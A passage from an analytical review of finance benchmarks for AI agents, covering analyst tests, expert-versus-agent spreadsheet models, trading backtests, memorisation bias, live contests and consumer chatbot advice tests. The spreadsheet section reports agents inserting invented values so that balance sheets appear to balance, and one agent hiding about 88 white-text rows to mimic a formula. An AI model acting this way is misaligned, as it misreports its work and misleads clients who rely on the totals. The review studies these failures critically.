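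All fourteen agents missed a change in one company's forecast of its profit margin, from "around 20%" to "up to 20%". Eleven treated the article as a repeat because the company, period and number were the same. In another case, quarterly revenue was forecast in a headline to rise 10% from a year earlier. Every agent called the news positive, although the figures implied that revenue would fall at least 9% from the previous quarter, and investors had expected it to grow.

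The agents also differed greatly in how often they raised false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol marked 1.0% of the surrounding items as new and important, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 32.2%. On the recent articles alone, the rates were 1.2% and 44.9%. These figures only approximate the false-alarm rates, because no expert labelled the surrounding items and some of the alerts may have been justified. An agent's accuracy on the invented events does not predict its false-alarm rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 got almost the same number of labels right, but Opus raised over four times as many false alarms.

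### Spreadsheets by agents and by experts

Kensho's *FrontierFinance* is the only one of these benchmarks in which people did the same tasks as the agents and were graded with the same rubric. Each of its 25 tasks requires a complete financial model, a spreadsheet that projects a company's accounts or values a takeover. One task is to build a model of a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts, with a debt schedule, projected returns and a slide presentation. The agents could control a computer's screen and run commands. A spreadsheet fails the rubric's first check if it takes data from the wrong financial year, relies on unsuitable sources or contains only typed-in numbers with no formulas.

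Experts built models for ten of the tasks, and experts also marked all the results.

| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 1.0 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Quicker to rebuild than to repair | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The experts clearly outscored Opus 4.6, but their lead over GPT-5.4 is uncertain. GPT-5.4 scored higher on three of the ten tasks, and a 95% interval for the experts' average lead runs from about −2 to 14 points. Both models are now several releases old, and the leading agents of late 2026 may well have caught up with the experts.

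The experts and the agents differed more in the types of mistakes they made than in their average scores. The experts' spreadsheets worked properly, but some of their forecasts were crude, such as an unexplained constant growth rate. The agents tended to write plausible accounts of the business but then connect the wrong cells, or type in a number where a formula should have been. In several cases, an agent made a balance sheet balance by inserting invented values, so a client would see matching totals and have no reason to look further. One agent built about 88 hidden rows with white text to imitate a standard spreadsheet function.

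Model judges missed some of these problems. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% over all 25 tasks, while the experts gave it 70.9% on the ten they marked. Even with the detailed rubric, the judge consistently scored the agents' work higher than the experts did.

### What half marks mean without a human score

| Test | Size | Best score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
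| Vals AI, version 2 | 927 questions | 65.4%, gated partial credit | None given |
| Wang and colleagues | 928 questions | 58.8% of rubric points | None given |
| Samaya's *FrontierFinance* | 220 requests | 56.0% of criteria | None given |
| Harris | 82 events | 52.4%, all labels right | None given |
| Kensho's *FrontierFinance* | 25 spreadsheet tasks | 70.9%, expert marks on 10 tasks | 77.2% |

Kensho's experts scored 77%, with more than two working days per task, so the 56% should be compared with that rather than with 100%. On Deep FinResearch Bench, professional analysts' reports averaged 2.84 on a four-point quality scale and the agents' reports averaged 2.31, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a vendor's guide for buyers.

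Samaya's rubrics probably have a similar ceiling, because they average 52 criteria per request and few analysts would think of every item that another analyst had listed. The researchers acknowledge that two analysts could give equally valid answers to an open request and the one closer to the rubric would score higher. The same doubt applies to the 52.4% in Harris's test, since some labels are matters of opinion and a second analyst would not have matched all of them either. A human score on even 20 of the tasks would make these results much easier to interpret.

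The percentage also doesn't show how the unmet criteria are distributed across answers. An agent could score 50% by meeting half the criteria in every answer, or by producing a mixture of perfect answers and worthless ones. Of the criteria that the experts considered essential, Samaya's own system met 80% for the easiest third of the requests and 37% for the hardest third. Without a gate, an answer that meets half its criteria might get the crucial figure wrong. A score of 50% is therefore good evidence that an agent's reports need checking, but it doesn't reliably show how far the agent is from an analyst's standard.

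### What the tests simplify

All five tests rely on public information, as FinanceBench does, and leave out the paid databases that many analysts use. Most provide the same tools for every task. The companies are mostly large and listed in the United States, and their filings follow a standard layout. In Wang and colleagues' results, the better models scored 6 to 9 points lower on questions about single-event announcements, which vary more in form, than on questions about annual reports.

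The questions are also clearer than real requests. Wang and colleagues told their writers to state every assumption that was not obvious, and to include a step in the rubric only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would agree that it belonged there. This makes the marking fairer, but it excludes cases in which experts disagree, and those may be the cases a client is paying for advice on. Wang and colleagues say that the scores do not validate an agent for use in financial decisions.

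None of the tests includes a client who can answer the agent's questions. An analyst told to "compare our margins with the competition" will ask which competitors and which years. Samaya's writers deliberately kept some vagueness in their requests, such as unexplained ticker symbols and references to the latest quarter, but the agent has to guess what they mean.

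## Backtests and live trading

A trading test scores a language model by how much money it makes or loses from buying and selling, so it needs no rubric. Most researchers use a backtest, a simulation on past market data, but since 2025 several groups have also let models trade at live prices. Profit is an imperfect measure of skill because it can also come from luck, a rising market or the model's memory of what prices did next.

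### From a day's news to a return

FinBen's trading task runs each model inside FinMem, an agent published in 2023. The agent gives the model the number of shares the investor holds in one company, along with past prices and news about that company, sorted into short-, medium- and long-term information. The model must reply with "buy", "sell" or "hold", a short reason, and the items that support the decision. The software records a simulated trade and repeats the process for the next day. The printed prompt also instructs the model to be risk-seeking after both gains and losses, but one of these two instructions is presumably a misprint.

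At the end, the tester computes three main figures. If the account is worth $V_0$ at the start and $V_T$ at the end, then

$$\text{total return} = \frac{V_T - V_0}{V_0}.$$

The Sharpe ratio compares the reward with the risk:

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\bar{R} - R_f}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average return, $R_f$ is what a safe investment pays, and $\sigma_R$ is the volatility, or standard deviation, of the returns. A strategy that earns 11% a year with a volatility of 20%, when safe investments pay 3%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4.

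The maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low:

$$\text{maximum drawdown} = \max_{s<t} \frac{V_s - V_t}{V_s}.$$

An account that rises from $10,000 to $15,000, drops to $9,000 and finishes at $12,000 has a return of 20% and a maximum drawdown of 40%. The usual comparison for these figures is buy and hold, which means buying on the first day and making no further trades.

### FinBen's ten stocks

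Xie and colleagues ran the test on ten stocks over about a year. GPT-4 returned 28.19% on average, with a stated 95% interval of ±25.27 points, while buying and holding returned −4.00% ± 22.39 points. Google's Gemini came second with 14.95%. Smaller models could not follow the instructions and simply held.

Both strategies traded the same ten stocks, so comparing their results stock by stock is more informative than comparing their intervals. The intervals overlap, with GPT-4's running from about 3% to 53% and the other from −26% to 18%. They are wide largely because the stocks differed so much from one another, so the overlap does not settle the comparison.

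| Stock | Buy and hold | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −25.2% | 68.3% | −0.9% |
| Netflix | 34.6% | 36.4% | 5.6% |
| Amazon | −16.4% | 10.6% | 11.4% |
| Microsoft | 17.2% | 25.8% | −5.4% |
| Apple | 12.7% | 21.2% | −6.8% |
| Google | 6.3% | 13.3% | 16.5% |
| Disney | −0.1% | 31.3% | −20.3% |
| General Motors | 0.3% | 10.6% | −7.0% |
| Nio | −49.4% | 24.8% | −48.4% |
| Coinbase | −18.5% | 25.8% | −14.2% |

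GPT-4 beat buy and hold on all ten. If each stock were a separate coin toss, that would happen about once in a thousand tries. The average advantage in this table is 31 points, and a 95% interval for it runs from roughly 8 to 53, which excludes zero. (The GPT-4 column averages 26.8% rather than the published 28.19%, so the paper's two tables do not quite agree.)

The results for the ten stocks are not independent, though, because the stocks traded in the same year and most belong to large American technology or consumer companies. One good call about the market would have helped with many of them. Tesla and Nio, two electric car makers whose shares fell, account for more than half of the total advantage. GPT-4 was also the best of six models, and the best of several results is usually due partly to luck. GPT-4o, a newer model in the same agent, beat buy and hold on only five stocks and lost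 5.54% on average.

The agent could apparently profit from falling prices too. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 25.2137% on Tesla, exactly the percentage lost by holding the stock, as if it had bet against Tesla throughout. A saver who follows advice to sell normally just sells their shares and earns nothing if the price falls further.

The test is therefore decent evidence that GPT-4 in this agent traded these stocks well in that year. It is weak evidence that the agent would do well the next year, and even weaker evidence that a person would do well by following the stock picks of a chatbot that lacks FinMem's daily feed of prices and news.

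### Models that remember the test period

Look-ahead bias occurs when a backtest uses information that nobody had at the time. Testers have long known to keep future prices out of the data, but that is not enough with a language model, because a model trained in 2024 may have learned what happened in 2022 during training. This is the same problem as the contamination found in question sets.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured how much GPT-4o has memorized. They gave it a date and asked for a figure, or front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* and asked for the date. Its training cut-off is October 2023.

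| What GPT-4o had to supply | Before the cut-off | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Daily close of the S&P 500 share index | 0.6% average error | 16.9% average error |
| Direction of the index that day, implied by its answers | 80.6% right | 45.7% right |
| US unemployment above or below 4% | 99.3% right | 52.9% right |
| Year of a day's headlines | 98.5% right | 28.8% right |
| Exact date of the headlines | 47.0% right | 7.9% right |

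Correctly predicting the market's direction on four days out of five would quickly make a trader a lot of money. The models' recall was better for prominent companies and recent years, which are also what most trading papers test on.

The bias can occur even when the model does not recall a price. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a cheerful 2007 article about housing. A reader at the time would have called it optimistic, but a model trained on text about the 2008 crash may label it negative, even though the prompt contains only text from 2007.

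Telling a model to ignore information after a certain date does not stop it from using that information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later quarters up to its training cut-off. For quarters after the training cut-off, it was right 40% of the time, though there were no more than six of them.

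They also argue that no one could show that such an instruction works. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters that the model would have if its training had stopped on day $t$, and $\theta$ its actual parameters. The researcher wants the forecast that $\theta_t$ would give but can only observe forecasts from $\theta$. A correct forecast might come from skill or memory, and a wrong one might be a real error or an imitation of someone who does not know the outcome. This is a sound objection to treating a backtest as proof of skill, but it does not show that the model has no skill, or how many percentage points memory adds to a given return.

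### Hidden names, altered facts and dated models

One way researchers have tried to get around the problem is to hide names, dates and numbers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed them from the opening statements of company earnings calls, but GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. For Apple, it also got the quarter and year right 93.2% of the time. It correctly named the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a text about production delays, a large overseas order and "design centers".

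Other findings they cite are more favourable to masking. In one study, masked text predicted returns about as well as the original. In another, forecasts from anonymised headlines were better than forecasts from the originals, even for dates within the training period, which suggests that the company's name distracted the model more than it helped. Masking probably works better for obscure companies than for Apple, but information may still leak even when the model can't guess the name.

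Another method is to alter the facts. *Profit Mirage* describes a test of five agents, all running on GPT-4o, with ten large American stocks between January 2022 and June 2023. The researchers changed or removed important news, replaced price histories and altered financial ratios, then checked whether each agent's prediction changed. FinMem kept the same prediction in 82% of cases and TradingAgents, the most responsive of the five, in 69%. The researchers take this as a sign of memory, which it may be, but an agent could also have good reason to keep a prediction when only some of the inputs change. Running the same test on dates after the training cut-off, where there is nothing to remember, would help distinguish these explanations.

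*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a further option, a statistical test of whether a model's apparent predictive power is tied to memorisation. The test diagnoses the bias but does not remove it. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometric method, makes a fairly optimistic case that economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design. Some teams have trained models on text in date order, so that a 2015 version has been trained on nothing later. This prevents leakage, but a model trained on less text may also be less capable, in which case its results are weak evidence about a commercial chatbot.

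The simplest remedy is to test only on dates after the model's training cut-off. Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend this, but warn against adding a few later months to a long backtest as a "robustness check", because such a small sample can miss a large effect of memorization.

### The same agents after the cut-off

*Profit Mirage* compares the five agents' results in two half-years, one in 2021, before GPT-4o's cut-off, and one in 2024, after it. The market rose by almost the same amount in both (13.79% and 13.35%). The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, with FinMem's falling most, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

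Memory is a likely reason for the drop in returns. However, the comparison covers only two half-years, which can differ in ways that the market's total rise does not capture, such as which stocks went up and how steadily. The paper also overstates the drop when it says returns "evaporate", since they fell by half but were still positive.

The paper's later results are more favourable to the agents. Between July 2024 and June 2025, TradingAgents, HedgeAgents and FinRobot each beat buy and hold on all six assets tested: Apple, Nvidia, Tesla, BYD, Tencent and Bitcoin. TradingAgents gained 59.3% on Nvidia, against 27.8% from holding. The simulation included trading costs, and memory cannot explain the result because the whole period fell after the cut-off. However, the test covered only one year and six famous assets, five of which rose. The researchers also ran all the rival systems themselves,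 and their own system, FactFin, came first on every asset. FactFin has the model write a trading program instead of making each decision, and favours programs whose decisions change when the facts change.

### Retests over twenty years

Short tests on a few famous stocks are biased even if the model remembers nothing about the test period. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier evaluations of trading agents, many of which cover less than a year and fewer than ten stocks. Researchers who choose Tesla and Amazon today already know that both companies did well. This survivorship bias makes any strategy that buys stocks look better than it is.

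Li and colleagues first reran FinMem on Tesla for the six months from October 2022, when holding the stock lost 20.5%. The original study reported a 61.8% gain, but the rerun gained 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o. The conditions differed because the original study left out details such as trading costs, and Li and colleagues charged a standard commission. Both reruns still did much better than holding the stock. On Amazon over the same months, FinMem gained 2.8% with GPT-4o-mini and lost 20.1% with GPT-4o.

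The main retest covers 2004 to 2024. For each period, a rule picked stocks from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock market. One rule picked five stocks at random, and another picked stocks that had recently risen, known as momentum stocks. The agents then traded each stock separately. FinAgent is another language-model agent, and ARIMA is a standard statistical method that forecasts a series from its past values.

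| | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random stocks, yearly return | 6.7% | −0.1% | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| Random stocks, Sharpe ratio | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Momentum stocks, yearly return | 9.9% | 3.6% | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| Momentum stocks, Sharpe ratio | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

FinMem did badly throughout. FinAgent's 14.0% a year on momentum stocks is the best return in the table, but its low Sharpe ratio suggests that a minority of big winners produced it. Li and colleagues also estimated alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market does not explain:

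$$R_s - R_f = \alpha + \beta\,(R_m - R_f) + \varepsilon,$$

where $R_s$ is the strategy's return, $R_m$ the market's, $\beta$ the strategy's sensitivity to the market and $\varepsilon$ the remainder. FinAgent's alpha was 6.6% a year, which would be excellent if it were reliable. With a p-value of 0.35, a strategy with no skill would show an alpha at least that far from zero about a third of the time.

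Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The first claim is well supported, but the second is much less so because they count a year as falling only if the S&P 500 lost at least 20%, and 2008 appears to be the only such year in the period. The index fell by slightly less than that in 2022.

The agents did worse than simple methods even though, as the researchers acknowledge, the models may have remembered much of this period. This strengthens the negative result and suggests that remembering prices when asked for them is different from using them to trade. Look-ahead bias can make any single backtest untrustworthy without making every agent profitable. The retest covers just two agents, with models that are now about two years old, so it doesn't show what a well-designed agent with a late-2026 model could do.

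### Live contests and the role of luck

Training data cannot contain events that have not happened yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) therefore tests models on estimating economic indicators before the official figures are released. Live trading tests do the same with future prices.

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 asks whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. In autumn 2025 it gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies, with identical instructions and market data. According to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, they traded perpetual contracts, which follow a coin's price without an expiry date and typically allow bets larger than the account. The first season lasted about two weeks, and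 ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Qwen gained 22% in two weeks, which is a large return, but the six accounts together shrank from $60,000 to about $42,300. The ranking also depended heavily on the closing date. After nine days, DeepSeek led with $22,031, a return of 120%, while Qwen had $18,014, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. DeepSeek then lost more than half of its balance.

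A rough calculation shows how long a test must run before skill stands out from luck. If a strategy's true yearly Sharpe ratio is $S$ and the test lasts $T$ years, the average result lies about

$$S\sqrt{T}$$

standard errors above zero. Researchers usually want at least two. The last column gives the Sharpe ratio that a strategy would need to reach that mark on a single account.

| Test | Length | Sharpe ratio needed |
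|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | About 2 weeks | 10 |
| Currency trading at the University of Hong Kong | 6 weeks | 5.9 |
| Agent Market Arena, first results | 2 months | 4.9 |
| FinBen | About 1 year | 2.0 |
| Li and colleagues | 20 years | 0.45 |

Buying and holding had Sharpe ratios between 0.3 and 0.7 in the twenty-year retest. Even a strategy with a good ratio of 1 would need four years to show a profit at two standard errors, and usually longer to show that it beats the market. A two-week ranking is therefore almost no evidence of which model is the better investor. The two weeks do provide some evidence about risk, since four of the six accounts lost more than 40%. No sensible adviser would allow that with a client's savings, whatever the average result over many years.

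Other live tests cover more markets or more models. *When Agents Trade* (2025) introduces Agent Market Arena, which runs several agent designs with several models each, so researchers can separate the effect of the design from that of the model. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tests 21 models managing whole portfolios at live prices. In *AI-Trader* (2025), six models trade American stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, and must find their own information. Tests with simulated money like these are cheaper to run than tests with real money, but the tester has to assume trading costs, such as fees and poor prices, that a real balance would already reflect.

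Trading costs matter because some agents trade often. In the twenty-year retest, the share FinMem spent on commission was five to nine times as large as FinAgent's. Jiang, Li and colleagues found in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* that more frequent trading did not necessarily bring higher returns. In their test at the University of Hong Kong, models traded currencies on the live market under identical conditions. After six weeks, Qwen, Kimi and Seed had the highest returns, GPT and GLM were close to break-even, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude had larger losses.

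Qwen did well in both this test and Alpha Arena, which is mildly encouraging, although any one of ten equally skilled models would finish in the top three 30% of the time by chance. DeepSeek made money in Alpha Arena, where it came second, but was among the clear losers in this test. The contests used different markets and probably different model versions, so the results don't contradict each other, but DeepSeek's Alpha Arena ranking was a poor guide to how it would do in the currency market.

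## Tests of consumer chatbots on personal money questions

People ask chatbots how to invest their savings, whether they can claim a tax refund, and how much they can borrow for a house. A consumer organisation, a software company and several universities have tested chatbots, or the models behind them, on questions like these, with results that seem to conflict. The software company found that models get 57% of money questions wrong, while economists at MIT and Stanford found that following a model's advice would bring most people closer to the choices recommended in economic theory.

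### The Which? tests

In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 common questions to six AI tools: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity. The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Researchers used a clean browser each time. Experts, including staff from the organisation's money and legal helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which mainly means giving clear warnings. Perplexity came first with 71% and Meta AI last with 55%. ChatGPT scored 64%.

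These scores combine all four subjects, so they don't show which tool is best on money questions. The individual answers are more informative. In one question, the researchers deliberately used the wrong limit, asking how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a British account in which savings and investments grow tax-free, and the most a saver could pay in that year was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure, so a saver who followed it could have paid in too much and broken the tax rules.

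FinanceBench questions contain no false beliefs for the model to correct, but a person who needs advice may well have misunderstood the rules. A saver who overpays because the chatbot didn't question their mistaken figure makes an error of omission.

For another question, the tools had to check a tax code and explain how to claim a refund. ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to the free government service, but also to companies that charge for the same help. According to Which?, such companies are notorious for high fees, and some have reportedly submitted fraudulent claims. A marker who only compared the replies with a reference answer might have passed both, because they included the free service.

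In 2026, Which? tested the free versions of five tools solely on money, using 15 questions it chose from search trends. Specialists marked the answers in their own fields, giving up to 20 points for each of five slightly different criteria.

| Criterion | Gemini | Copilot | Google AI Overviews | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 66% | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| Honesty | 69% | 69% | 69% | 65% | 69% |
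| Relevance and usefulness | 67% | 66% | 64% | 58% | 56% |
| Clarity and context | 70% | 71% | 63% | 66% | 68% |
| Ethical responsibility | 69% | 60% | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Overall | 68% | 66% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

Gemini's 67% for accuracy is an average mark, not the share of its answers that were right. Accuracy makes up only a fifth of the overall score, so an answer could in principle get nothing for accuracy and still score 80%. About half of Gemini's eight-point lead over Perplexity comes from its marks for ethical responsibility.

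The tools did best on questions with a settled answer that is easy to find online, such as the value of the state pension. They did worse on questions whose answers change often. When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that does not exist and Copilot quoted inaccurate rates. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. When asked how to find a lost pension, ChatGPT recommended an advice service that had closed.

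Unlike most benchmarks, this test allowed for a conversation. When the researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity prompted them for both salary and deposit, while the two Google tools prompted them only for salary. The researchers did not name their country when they asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave insurers' look-back period as 60 to 180 days. British insurers usually ask about at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who relied on the shorter period could leave out a condition they needed to declare.

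Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said its own runs with web search switched on gave different results. Josh Wilson, who ran the test, responded to Google's objection in *Can AI replace financial advice?*, an interview with Rowe. He argued that if the testers could get a bad answer, anyone could, and that even one bad answer in 10 or 20 would do great harm because so many people use these tools.

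That is a good reason to take the errors seriously, but it does not make the ranking reliable. One answer that scores zero for accuracy lowers a tool's accuracy score by up to 6.7 points, so two such answers could account for the whole gap between Gemini and ChatGPT. Perplexity came first in 2025 and joint last in 2026, but the questions, criteria and software had all changed, so the drop is weak evidence that it got worse.

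### Saturn's 121 questions

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (September 2026) reports a much larger test. The company put 121 questions about money to 18 models, including free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. The subjects included debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. Each model answered each question five times, producing more than 10,000 replies. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) gives the main results, which exclude one model that its maker had since retired.

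| Models and questions | Replies that passed |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 43% |
| Easy questions, with no calculation | 54% |
| Hard questions, with several parts, interacting tax rules and precise figures | 12% |
| Free models | 37% |
| Paid models | 51% |
| Best model, Claude Opus 5 (reasoning) | 61% |
| The same model on hard questions | 33% |
| Best free model, ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 44% |
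| Worst free model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |

Some models failed 99% of the harder questions, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). There was a 14-point gap between free and paid models, which matters because people who can't afford an adviser are also likely to use a free chatbot.

Saturn sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, so it has a commercial reason to show that general chatbots are unreliable without an adviser or specialist software. Its chief executive also wants the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, to regulate AI, according to Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*. These interests don't make the results wrong, but Saturn chose the questions and a very strict marking rule.

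That rule was all-pass marking, and the required points included figures, rules, warnings and deadlines. If a question has $k$ required points and a model supplies each with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{pass}) = p^k.$$

If a reply must include six points to pass, and a chatbot supplies each one independently 90% of the time, the pass rate is $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$. With partial credit, the same replies would average 90%.

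| Required points | Each supplied 80% of the time | Each supplied 90% of the time | Each supplied 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 86% |
| 6 | 26% | 53% | 74% |
| 12 | 7% | 28% | 54% |

The rule helps explain why the pass rate was only 54% even on easy questions. It may also explain part of the drop on hard questions, which probably had more required points, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. A model that supplies 90% of the required points would fall to a 12% pass rate only if questions had about 20 points each. The formula is a rough guide that probably underestimates pass rates, because missing points are likely to cluster. A model that misreads a pension rule, for example, will get several things wrong at once.

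The strict rule matters because omissions account for about 55% of failures, or roughly 32% of all replies. Randall reports that 18.4% of failures came from leaving out a required figure, limit or deadline, and 37.1% from answers that were incomplete in some other way. Another 25% of replies failed for other reasons. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or about one reply in 29, and out-of-date guidance made up 2.3%.

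Even if omissions are ignored, about a quarter of the replies have something else wrong with them. Many omissions are also harmful. For example, a chatbot may describe a tax relief correctly but leave out the deadline, causing someone to miss it. But a reply also fails if it only omits a general warning, just as it would if it invented a rule. A gate like the one in Vals AI's analyst test, which gives zero only for missing essentials, would separate serious omissions from minor ones.

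The worst errors could be very expensive. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*, describes two. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly explained a pension tax rule in a way that could have cost a saver £17,500. Answering a question about student loans, a model invented a rule that borrowers can stop repaying if they move abroad. Randall adds that the wrong answers sounded as fluent and authoritative as the right ones.

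The 43% average would also be easier to interpret next to a score for human advisers under the same all-pass rule. The experts in Kensho's spreadsheet test scored only 77%, even with partial credit. Qualified advisers answering from memory might also fail many questions under the all-pass rule, although they can look up a deadline before writing to a client.

### One client, seven chatbots

Researchers at the University of Georgia compared the advice of seven chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity) instead of marking it against an answer key. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes the study, which appeared in June 2026. The study used three invented clients. One was 30, earned $100,000, supported a spouse and two children, and wanted to know how much to keep for emergencies. Another, aged 67, asked how much to withdraw from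 retirement savings each year. The third had $300,000 to invest and disliked risk.

All seven chatbots recommended that the retiree withdraw 4% a year, which is traditional financial planning advice. They agreed much less on the other two questions. Claude recommended $37,500 in emergency savings regardless of the client's race or gender, about $10,000 more than the others' average. Gemini suggested that the investor see a professional and did not give an amount.

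The researchers also changed the client's race and gender while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. Meta AI suggested safer portfolios for women, and DeepSeek told African American clients to hold no cash. Swarn Chatterjee, one of the researchers, thinks a model may assume that a minority client would take longer to find a new job. If so, the larger fund might be sensible, but the client would have no way of knowing what the model had assumed.

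Overall, the researchers considered the advice sound. Three clients are too few to show how large or common the differences are, and a model's answers vary even between runs of the same prompt. Measuring an effect of race or gender requires many different prompts.

### Simulating a lifetime of advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,000 American adults through an online survey platform and kept the responses of 952. Each person described their finances to an imagined AI adviser, then asked how much to spend in the coming year and how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount.

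The researchers judged the advice against life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should spread their income over a lifetime. It recommends saving during working life and drawing on those savings after a job loss and in retirement, so that spending stays fairly steady. It also recommends owning shares through funds that hold many companies, and keeping a smaller proportion of savings in shares later in life.

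The researchers simulated 1,000 people from age 22 until death, at 90 at the latest. Each person asked for advice every year and followed it exactly. In one example, a 26-year-old earned $68,810, or $62,223 after tax, and had $24,380 saved.

1. The program picks a prompt by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status. In this case, a 25-year-old had asked how to go out more without sacrificing savings, and where to put money as interest rates fall.
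2. It replaces the age and the amounts in the prompt with those of the simulated person and sends the prompt to GPT-5.2.
3. GPT-5.2 advises keeping three to six months of essential expenses in cash, investing 15 to 25% of income in broad funds, and moving $300 to $600 a month into a separate account for fun.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turns this text into amounts: $44,378 to spend, $5,400 for bonds and cash, and $12,445 for broad share funds.
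5. The program draws the year's investment returns and any change in job or pay at random. The person turns 27 with $43,310 and asks again.

The fourth step seems to have gone wrong in this example. The $5,400 equals twelve months at $450, the midpoint of the range for the fun account, so GPT-5 Mini apparently recorded spending money as savings. This raised the person's saving rate from 20% to 29% of take-home pay. Such mistakes probably don't explain the main results, because the researchers also asked GPT-5.2 for amounts directly, without the translation step, and got very similar patterns over the life cycle.

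The advice would bring most people closer to the theory's broad recommendations. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and shares made up about 30% of the average respondent's financial wealth. In the simulation, nearly everyone owned shares, which made up around 65% of financial wealth on average, and that proportion fell after about age 45. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000, while almost everyone in the simulation had more than that by age 30.

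An improvement of this size assumes that people follow the advice perfectly for decades. When the researchers applied the advice once to the respondents' actual finances, the proportion who owned shares rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average holding by about 5 points. They stress that they measured the effect of following the advice, and that experiments are needed to find out whether people do follow it.

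The results were similar with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. The simulation does not allow borrowing, even though "debt" was among the most prominent words in people's prompts. It also leaves out decisions about insurance and housing.

### Round numbers and job loss

The advice was weaker on details. In the simulation, 31% of recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and 34% of recommended amounts were multiples of $5,000. More than 98% of withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of savings, the figure all seven chatbots gave in the Georgia study. Under the theory, almost everyone would withdraw more. Retirees who follow the 4% rule therefore live more frugally than they need to, at least if they don't want to leave money to their heirs.

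Rules of thumb also have advantages, since 10% is easier to remember than 11.3%. They do more harm when circumstances change suddenly. When the simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and so did their recommended spending, even though they had savings for this purpose. In the theoretical model, spending barely falls. The advice also seldom included rebalancing, which means selling some investments and buying others to restore the original mix after prices move.

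Choukhmane and colleagues also worked out how patient a person would have to be for the recommended saving to make sense. In simplified form, a person in the model chooses spending $c_t$ in each year $t$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \beta^t \, \frac{c_t^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $\gamma$ measures dislike of risk and $\beta$ is the weight on next year's well-being relative to this year's. Economists normally expect $\beta$ to be slightly below 1. The advice implied a value of 1.034, so well-being ten years from now would count about 40% more than the same well-being today. Few people feel that way. The researchers suggest that the model may set a high target because people tend to save less than they are told to, which would make the advice reasonable for typical users but too strict for those who follow it exactly.

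### Lay prompts and expert prompts

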